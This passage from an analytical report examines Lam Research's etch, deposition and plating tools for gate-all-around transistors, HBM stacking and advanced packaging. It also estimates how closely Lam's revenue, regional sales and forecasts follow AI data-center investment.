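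Lam's machine for the silicon-germanium etch is Selis, which uses low-energy radicals and a gentler thermal mode. *Precision Selective Etch And The Path To 3D*, an article by Lam in Semiconductor Engineering, explains the difficulty in terms of bond energies. The etchant's energy can fall anywhere within a 4.9-electronvolt range when removing silicon but leaving silicon oxide, and within a range of less than 0.3 electronvolts when removing silicon-germanium but leaving silicon. Lam claims that Selis leaves the silicon undamaged, but the article gives no selectivity to compare with the Fudan result. A companion machine, Prevos, trims thin layers with reactive vapor.

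Lam classes Argos as a selective etch machine, but it mainly cleans and conditions surfaces with a radical-rich plasma. The Fudan team tried a similar treatment, exposing the silicon to hydrogen radicals before each burst of etching, and reduced its roughness from 0.087 to 0.069 nanometers. According to Statementdog, Archer said on the July 2026 call that moving from FinFET to gate-all-around roughly doubles the number of surface treatments and that Argos was winning customers at 2 nanometers and below. Lam Research (2022) reported that Samsung, an early user of its selective etch machines, was using them for nearly a dozen steps in developing advanced logic chips.

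### Wrapping the gate

The gate has to coat the underside of each sheet as evenly as the top, so chipmakers use ALD. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* describes a process developed by the Belgian research center imec. Engineers first oxidize the silicon surface, then use ALD to add an insulating layer of hafnium oxide and the gate metal. Each round of ALD coats all the sheets at once.

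The gap between the sheets in a gate-all-around transistor limits how much insulator and metal can fit between them. If the sheets are 10 nanometers apart and each facing surface carries 3 nanometers of insulator, only 4 nanometers remain for metal. FinFET makers could adjust the voltage at which a transistor switches by making the metal thicker or thinner. Gate-all-around makers have much less room to do this, yet TSMC's 2-nanometer process, N2, offers six switching voltages for each of its two transistor types.

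Lam's Striker machines deposit insulators by ALD, and its ALTUS Halo machines deposit molybdenum. IBM and Lam will use both, along with Kiyo and Akara, to validate complete processes for stacked-sheet transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM and Lam Research team up on High NA EUV dry resist*. IBM (2026) says the aim is to make logic chips beyond the 1-nanometer generation, so we can't infer from this plan which machines TSMC uses now.

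Applied Materials sells Trillium, an ALD machine for metal gates, as well as epitaxy and etch machines. Its *DRAM and Advanced Packaging Master Class* (2026) puts the company's combined share of "materials engineering" for gate-all-around transistors and their wiring at around 50%. That category is broader than etch and deposition, but the figure makes it unlikely that Lam dominates the whole process.

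### Which accelerators have these transistors

AMD's Instinct MI455X, announced in July 2026, is the clearest example of an AI accelerator with gate-all-around transistors. Its compute dies use N2, but the package also contains dies made with N3P, a 3-nanometer FinFET process, according to Rißka's *AMD Instinct MI455X vorgestellt*. TechNews' *超微 AI 晶片進擊，最新 GPU 與 CPU 產品採 2 奈米製程，台積助攻* (2026) reported that suppliers expected deliveries to bring TSMC more orders, but what they expected in July doesn't show how many AMD has shipped since.

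Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a 4-nanometer-class FinFET process. Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation and the MI455X's main rival, probably uses a 3-nanometer TSMC process, which would also make it a FinFET design. So most accelerators in late 2026 probably still don't need the release etch or the inner spacers, but they do need HBM and Lam's more general etch and deposition steps.

### Drilling and filling a through-silicon via

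HBM dies go through much the same wafer processing as ordinary DRAM. According to Applied Materials' *HBM*, a company article from about 2024, they need around 19 extra steps, which adds less than 3% to the roughly 700 for a conventional DRAM die. Ten of the extra steps are on the front of the wafer and nine are on the back.

The first is the TSV etch. Fluorine radicals attack silicon without any help from ions, so an ordinary fluorine plasma would also etch sideways under the mask. To limit this, Lam's Syndion machine rapidly alternates between etching a short distance and depositing a protective film in the hole. When etching resumes, ions clear the film from the floor but mostly miss the walls. Each round leaves a slight ripple in the wall, and shorter rounds leave smaller ones.

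An oxide liner then insulates the silicon from the copper. Lam's Striker deposits the liner by ALD, while Applied Materials uses CVD. A sputtering machine adds a tantalum-based barrier and a copper seed. Lam's SABRE 3D then plates copper from the bottom up. If the seed doesn't cover a patch low on the wall, the plating can leave a void there. A polishing machine removes the excess copper.

In an interview for *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up* (Alsop, 2024), Lam's Aaron Fellis said that all the major memory makers use Syndion, Striker and SABRE 3D. That supports Lam's claim to be well established in HBM, but a memory maker can use Lam's machines and a rival's on the same production line.

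A TSV is much wider relative to its depth than a channel hole in 3D NAND. In about 2024, Applied Materials gave the standard TSV diameter as 5 micrometers and expected it to shrink to 3 or less. Memory makers thin HBM dies to about 1/25 of the original wafer thickness, or 31 micrometers if the wafer starts at 775. A 3-micrometer TSV through such a die has an aspect ratio of about 10, compared with 100 for the NAND hole. By the long-tube formula, about 13% of neutral particles would reach the bottom of the TSV, compared with 1.3% for the NAND hole.

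TSVs are difficult to make because of the amount of material involved. A TSV 5 micrometers wide and 31 deep has nearly 8,000 times the volume of a channel hole 100 nanometers wide and 10 micrometers deep. The etch has to remove all that silicon quickly, and the plating has to replace it with solid copper. Narrower TSVs leave room for more connections but make it harder to keep the bottom supplied with copper and additives from the plating bath. The films also have to be deposited at low temperature because the wafer already carries finished memory circuits.

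### Sixteen dies in the height of one wafer

The memory maker forms copper pillars and tiny solder joints called microbumps on the front of the wafer, then glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and turns it over. Grinding and polishing remove silicon almost down to the buried ends of the TSVs. A selective etch then exposes the copper, a film deposited at low temperature insulates the back, and further steps add metal pads. A bonding machine then joins the dies with heat and pressure.

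Thin silicon bends easily. A standard approximation, Stoney's formula, gives the curvature that a stressed film causes as

6σ*h* / *Mt*²,

where σ is the stress in the film, *h* is the film's thickness, *M* is the stiffness of the silicon and *t* is the silicon's thickness. Thinning the silicon to 1/25 therefore increases the curvature 25², or 625, times. The formula assumes that the film is far thinner than the silicon and that nothing holds the silicon flat, so this is only a rough guide. It does explain why Applied Materials sells a machine, Avila 2, that deposits a film on the back to balance the stress on the front.

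JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, allows a stack of HBM4, the current generation, to be about 775 micrometers high, the same as one unthinned wafer. A 16-high stack has 16 DRAM dies and a base die that handles communication with the processor. Sharing the height equally gives

775 / 17 ≈ 46 micrometers

for each die and its joint. If the DRAM dies are 31 micrometers thick, they take up 496 micrometers and leave 279 for everything else. With a base die of, say, 50 micrometers, each of the 16 joints could be at most 14 micrometers high. A 20-high stack on the same assumptions would leave about 5.

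Hybrid bonding would save that space by pressing the copper pads and surrounding insulator of two dies together without bumps. Applied Materials estimates that it could provide nearly a million connections per square millimeter, compared with close to 10,000 for microbumps. Polishing matters more because the surfaces have to be extremely flat and clean, but the process still uses insulator deposition, etching and copper plating.

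Each added die also adds a bond that could fail and ruin the stack. If each bond worked 99% of the time, only about 85% of 16-high stacks would have no bad bonds (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85).

### Lam's lead and Applied Materials' lead

Archer said on the July call that Lam was an industry leader in TSV etch and electroplating. A month earlier, Applied Materials had said it was first in HBM packaging equipment sales. Both can be right, because Lam's claim covers two kinds of step and Applied's covers total sales across the whole packaging process.

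Applied Materials has products for 15 of the 19 extra steps, including the sputtering and polishing machines that Lam lacks. In its article from about 2024, it claimed to receive more than half of all spending on process equipment for HBM packaging. If TSV etch and plating made up 30% of that spending, Lam could have 80% of those two markets and still have only 24% of the total.

Applied's description of the front-side steps is consistent with this. Applied names its own machines for the liner, the barrier and seed, and the polishing, but names none for the etch or the plating. This is weak evidence, since Applied also sells plating machines. It claimed "significant positions" in forming microbumps at leading customers, and in June 2026 it introduced Nokota VMax 2, which it says can fill TSVs narrower than 3 micrometers without voids. Neither company has published its market share for each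 step, which would show how large Lam's lead is.

Lam and Applied Materials also compete in the rest of the package. On Applied's *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive claimed that the company leads in advanced packaging overall.

### Wiring and filling the package

The finished HBM stacks go beside the processor dies on an interposer. AMD's MI455X uses TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026, *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*). The CoWoS-L interposer has small silicon bridges embedded in a molded material, which is cheaper than using one large slab of silicon. The bridges provide fine wiring only where neighboring dies need it.

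Layers of copper called redistribution layers spread the connections out to the coarser spacing of the circuit board. Chipmakers form the finest lines with the damascene process and thicker ones by plating copper into openings in a photoresist, then removing the resist. Archer expects each generation of packages to need more of these layers, denser copper and taller pillars, which would all require more plating.

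Some packages also stack processor dies. When a manufacturer bonds several small dies to a wafer, it has to fill the gaps between them to make a flat surface for the next layer. Lam sells a deposition machine, VECTOR TEOS 3D, for this. TEOS is a silicon-containing liquid whose vapor forms silicon oxide. Lam claims the machine can deposit films up to 60 micrometers thick, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research Introduces VECTOR TEOS 3D*.

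Thick films tend to crack, and they bend the wafer because the force they exert grows with their thickness. Lam claims that the machine can deposit more than 30 micrometers in one pass without cracks, clamps badly bowed wafers securely, and works nearly 70% faster than Lam's previous gapfill machines. The speed comparison doesn't include competitors' machines.

Thinning and bonding also put extra strain on the wafer's edge. Lam's Coronus DX deposits a protective film on the beveled edge, and Lam markets the tool for logic, 3D NAND and advanced packaging, according to TechPowerUp.

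### From round wafers to panels

Large packages waste much of a round wafer. Applied Materials expects designers to want interposers 14 times the reticle size within a few years. A reticle is roughly 860 square millimeters, so each interposer would cover about 12,000 square millimeters, the area of a square 110 millimeters on a side. Applied estimates that only four or five interposers of this area would fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. A 510-by-515-millimeter panel could hold 16 of the squares. A 310-by-310-millimeter panel would hold only four, or six if the package were 100 by 120 millimeters, so the benefit of the smaller panel depends on the package's shape.

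Lam has shipped plating and wet-processing systems for the larger panel to development programs in several regions, and Archer said Lam's first machine for the smaller panel would ship in 2026. These are early sales, and customers have not yet chosen most of their machines for volume production. The main technical problem is keeping the copper even over a much larger area.

Some panels may be glass, which is flat, rigid and a good insulator. Certain glasses also expand with heat at nearly the same rate as silicon, but copper expands more than glass, so copper-filled holes can crack the panel. Lam Research's *Glass Substrates Open the Window to Advancing AI Chip Packaging* links the company's Kallisto and Phoenix machines to the market for glass panels. Applied Materials has a broader range of panel tools, including lithography, sputtering, CVD and etch, and added large-area plating by acquiring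 NEXX.

Lam and imec are expanding their joint research on 3D integration. Lam Research's *Lam and imec Expand Collaboration to Advance Manufacturability* lists thick insulating films and plasma dicing among the subjects, along with new kinds of memory and further uses for Aether. Plasma dicing separates the dies on a wafer by etching the lanes between them instead of sawing. It causes less chipping and leaves fewer particles, which matters for hybrid bonding because a single particle can hold two dies apart.

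## How closely does demand for Lam's tools follow AI data-center spending?

Archer and Bettinger argue that AI increases Lam's sales in two ways. Chipmakers need to process more wafers, so they buy more machines of every kind, which raises total spending on wafer fabrication equipment. They are also moving to structures that need more etching and deposition per wafer, such as taller flash stacks and gate-all-around transistors, which raises the share of that spending Lam can compete for.

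In October 2025 Archer estimated that each $100 billion of added data-center investment leads to roughly $8 billion of WFE spending, according to AlphaStreet's *Lam Research Corporation (LRCX) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Statementdog reports that Bettinger, asked about this ratio by an analyst in July 2026, said it had probably been a little low and might now be $1–2 billion higher. That would make it $9–10 billion.

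### From $100 billion to Lam's sales

Lam's own market is only part of the $8 billion, which covers all WFE, including scanners and other machines outside Lam's SAM. The rest of the $100 billion goes to things like buildings, power equipment, networking and the profits of the companies that design and make the chips.

Lam's SAM was slightly above the mid-30s as a percentage of WFE in April 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. In July Bettinger put it at about 36% to 36.5% for the year, up from the low 30s at the start of 2025. As an illustration, suppose the SAM is 35% of WFE and Lam wins half of it. Lam's sales per $100 billion would then be

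$8 billion × 0.35 × 0.5 = $1.4 billion.

Bettinger's higher ratio, a SAM of 36% and a 50% share give an estimate of $1.6–1.8 billion. The ratio and the SAM come from Lam, but the share is an assumption.

Lam's results suggest that 50% is too high for new machines. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) reports revenue of $8.22 billion for the September 2026 quarter, including $5.73 billion in systems revenue (sales of new machines). Lam expected total revenue of about $8.60 billion in the December quarter. If its support business stays near $2.5 billion, systems revenue for the whole of 2026 will be about $19.8 billion, which is 13% of Lam's latest WFE forecast and about 35% of its SAM. At 13%, $8 billion of WFE would bring Lam about $1 billion in systems revenue.

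The figures give Lam a 50% share of its served available market (SAM) only if support revenue counts as spending on wafer fabrication equipment (WFE). On the July call, an analyst divided Lam's total expected revenue of about $30 billion by WFE spending of $150 billion and got 20%, which would be more than half of the SAM. Bettinger answered that the calculation might have included the support business, which "isn't purely WFE".

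### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Lam raised its forecast for 2026 spending on wafer fabrication equipment (WFE) on each call that year. The forecast was $135 billion in January, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and $140 billion in April, according to JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. In July it was in the low $150 billions. By October Lam expected the mid-$150 billions for 2026 and more than $200 billion for 2027, with the fastest growth in DRAM, according to the call transcript *Lam Research Corporation*.

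Longport reports Lam's figure for 2025 WFE as $110 billion, so WFE is on course to grow by about $45 billion in a year. At $8–10 billion of WFE per $100 billion of data-center investment, AI could account for all of that growth only if data-center investment rose by $450–560 billion. If it rose by less, the rest of the growth would have to come from other demand or higher prices. The comparison is also inexact because chipmakers have to install machines months before the extra chips reach a data center.

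The 2027 forecast is much less certain than the 2026 forecast, because growth to $200 billion depends partly on factories that chipmakers have yet to finish. Most of the 2026 machines had shipped by October.

Lam's forecast for its packaging sales rose even faster. In January it expected growth of more than 40%, in April more than 50%, and in July more than 70%. An analyst asked whether customers were buying in 2026 what they had planned to buy in 2027. Archer attributed the increase to several kinds of packaging, including HBM, but didn't say whether any of it was early buying. He also gave no dollar figure, so the growth rate doesn't show how much packaging adds to Lam's total.

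### Which chips the machines were for

Lam doesn't report its revenue from AI, but it does report the percentage of systems revenue that comes from each type of chip. The table converts those percentages into dollars. The March total comes from Lam Research (2026), and the June figures come from the July call.

| Revenue, $ billions | March 2026 quarter | June 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 2.0 | 1.9 |
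| DRAM | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flash and other non-volatile memory | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Logic and other | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Customer support | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.8 | 6.7 |

Flash and customer support together account for almost all of the growth between the two quarters. The flash spending was mainly to move server drives to flash with 256 or more layers. This fits the executives' account, but it means that one quarter's growth came largely from storage, the AI hardware farthest from the accelerator.

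Lam's sales of tools for making DRAM held steady at a record level. Customers bought the tools to make HBM, but also DDR5 and LPDDR5, which PCs and phones use as well as servers. Lam doesn't break out its sales by these uses.

In the foundry line, customers in China bought fewer machines for mature nodes, the older processes used to make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Investment in 2- and 3-nanometer production and in advanced packaging largely made up for the drop. The leading-edge factories make phone processors as well as AI processors.

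Customer support brought in 37% of Lam's revenue in the June quarter. It includes spare parts, maintenance, upgrades to installed machines and Reliant, a product line aimed mainly at mature nodes. Upgrades grew the most, and Bettinger linked their strength to investment in flash, so Lam depends on flash more than the systems figures alone show. Demand for spare parts depends on how heavily chipmakers use their factories. AI adds to that demand by keeping factories busy, but so do other uses of chips.

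Higher prices also helped Lam's profit margin, and they may have made revenue grow faster than the number of machines sold. Bettinger declined to say how much Lam had raised prices for comparable machines.

### China's share of the growth

Sales by region further complicate the link between demand for Lam's tools and AI data-center spending. China accounted for 43% of revenue in the September 2025 quarter (Lam Research, 2025) and 35% in the December quarter (Lam Research, 2026). Its share fell to 26% in the June 2026 quarter, compared with 27% for Taiwan and 20% for Korea. It returned to 35%, or $2.89 billion, in the September quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026).

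| Quarter ending | Total revenue, $ billions | China's share | From China, $ billions | From elsewhere, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5.32 | 43% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| December 2025 | 5.34 | 35% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| March 2026 | 5.84 | 34% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| June 2026 | 6.72 | 26% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| September 2026 | 8.22 | 35% | 2.9 | 5.3 |

Over the full year, about four-fifths of Lam's growth came from outside China, as one would expect if AI were the main cause. Between June and September, though, about three-quarters of the growth came from China, so accelerators made in Taiwan and memory made in Korea don't explain most of that record quarter's increase.

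Tools that Lam sells in China can still be used to make chips for AI. Its sales there include those to foreign companies' factories, such as Samsung's flash plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi. In the June quarter, sales to multinational companies in China grew while sales to Chinese companies fell, and Bettinger said in July that this might continue. Chinese companies also make AI chips and memory, along with mature-node chips that have little to do with data centers.

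In October 2025, Lam expected China to provide less than 30% of its 2026 revenue and a new US export rule to cost it about $600 million, according to Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. China's share was about 32% over the first nine months of 2026. It would have to fall to about 25% in the December quarter to bring the full-year figure below 30%.

### Clean rooms as a limit on sales

Chipmakers need clean-room space to install new etch machines. Clean rooms are large halls with filtered air and supplies of gas, power and cooling water, and building a factory with more of this space takes years. In January 2026 Lam said that a shortage of clean rooms was holding back WFE and would push more of the year's spending into the second half. It couldn't say how much spending the industry was losing. Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* says new factories should relieve the shortage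 in 2027 to 2028. Applied Materials described the same limit on its own growth, according to Statementdog's *應用材料 (AMAT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to Lam's customers.

The limit proved somewhat flexible. In July Archer said Lam had raised its WFE forecast from $140 billion to about $150 billion despite the shortage because customers had found a little extra space and dealt with bottlenecks. If one slow step holds up a production line, adding or speeding up a machine at that step lets the whole line make more chips, and the chipmaker may then spend money on the next bottleneck.

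Converting a flash factory to make chips with more layers also increases output without a new building. Lam estimates the industry's spending on these conversions at $40 billion and expects most of it before the end of 2027. By October 2025, the conversions had already moved faster than Lam expected. According to Statementdog's summary of that month's call, equipment demand came mainly from flash upgrades and advanced HBM, while the large AI data-center projects in the news were mostly still plans.

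Bettinger expected Lam's larger customers to open perhaps eight to ten new factories between July 2026 and the end of 2027. But EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) reports that shortages of clean-room space and some components could limit spending in 2027.

While fab space is short, Lam's sales depend as much on construction schedules as on data-center budgets. An extra $100 billion of data-center investment can't immediately lead to $8 billion of spending on wafer fabrication equipment if chipmakers have no room for the machines. A modest cut in data-center plans might not reduce Lam's sales at first, because other orders would fill the space.

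### How much flash will need

Archer expects Lam's SAM per flash wafer to double as chipmakers move to more than 500 layers. On the July call, he gave the starting point as 128 layers in his prepared remarks but as "200-plus" in answer to a question. Customers are now converting to 200-plus layers, so some of the increase would already have happened if it is measured from 128 layers, while all of it would still be to come if it is measured from 200-plus.

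In either case the SAM per wafer would grow more slowly than the number of layers. If it doubles as the count rises from 128 to 500 layers, a 3.9-fold increase, the SAM per layer falls by about half. If the count starts at 200, the SAM per layer falls by a fifth. If each layer stores the same amount of data, a chipmaker would then need less Lam equipment per unit of storage, and Lam's flash market would grow only if demand for storage rose faster than the equipment needed per unit fell.

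Atif Malik, an analyst at Citi, asked about a forecast that flash makers would produce too much in 2027 as consumer demand weakened, while DRAM remained in short supply. Archer replied that customers were still discussing upgrades for 2027 and that Lam's view of flash hadn't changed. He also said that Lam's business was much broader than flash, and that he expected DRAM spending to grow fastest in 2027, followed by foundry and logic, then flash.

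Upgrades still leave Lam exposed to a drop in flash spending, because they add storage capacity that can contribute to a glut, and chipmakers can postpone them if prices fall. Such a drop would hurt Lam more than the average toolmaker. Applied Materials put flash at less than 10% of WFE early in 2026, but it made up 12% of Lam's systems revenue in the March quarter and 23% in June. Archer says that in the longer term the upgrade cycle will start again when chipmakers move to 300 or 400 layers, with more factories to convert than last time.

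### If AI spending slows

Melissa Weathers of Deutsche Bank asked in July how resilient Lam would be if AI spending slowed or models became more efficient. Bettinger answered that chipmakers' undersupply in 2026 would carry over into 2027, so Lam was confident about spending on wafer fabrication equipment (WFE). That carryover is a good reason to expect a delay before a slowdown reaches Lam, but it is little help in estimating how far sales would fall afterward.

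Demand for Lam's tools could fall a long way even if data-center spending never declined. The machines last for years, so a chipmaker with steady output needs new ones mainly for replacement and for new generations of chips. If "added" investment in Archer's ratio means growth in yearly spending, a rise in data-center spending from $400 billion to $500 billion would imply $8 billion of WFE. A further rise to $550 billion the next year would imply only $4 billion, even though total data-center spending would be higher.

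Memory has repeatedly caused sharper drops in demand for Lam's tools. When memory prices are high, several companies expand at once. The new supply then pushes prices down, and the companies cut their equipment budgets. Lam's revenue fell 13% in its 2019 fiscal year, from $11.1 billion to $9.7 billion. In the next slump, quarterly revenue fell 39%, from $5.28 billion at the end of 2022 to $3.21 billion in mid-2023, as demand for PCs and phones weakened and US export controls cut sales to China.

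In the September 2023 quarter, systems revenue was only $2.06 billion, according to results published by Earnings Whispers (2024). Three years later it was 2.8 times as high. Customer support revenue also grew, from about $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion, but its share of total revenue fell from 41% to 30%. Lam therefore relies more on sales of new machines than it did in the last slump, and chipmakers can put off those purchases most easily. Support revenue offers some protection, but chipmakers that idle their machines also buy fewer spares.

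Customers are paying some money in advance. Lam held $2.43 billion of deferred revenue at the end of June 2026, $213 million more than in March, and down payments were the largest reason for the increase. Even if the full $2.43 billion were down payments, it would cover less than a third of one quarter's sales at the September level. Chipmakers have strong reasons to keep their places in the queue while machines and clean rooms are scarce, but those reasons would weaken if AI spending slowed just as the new factories opened.
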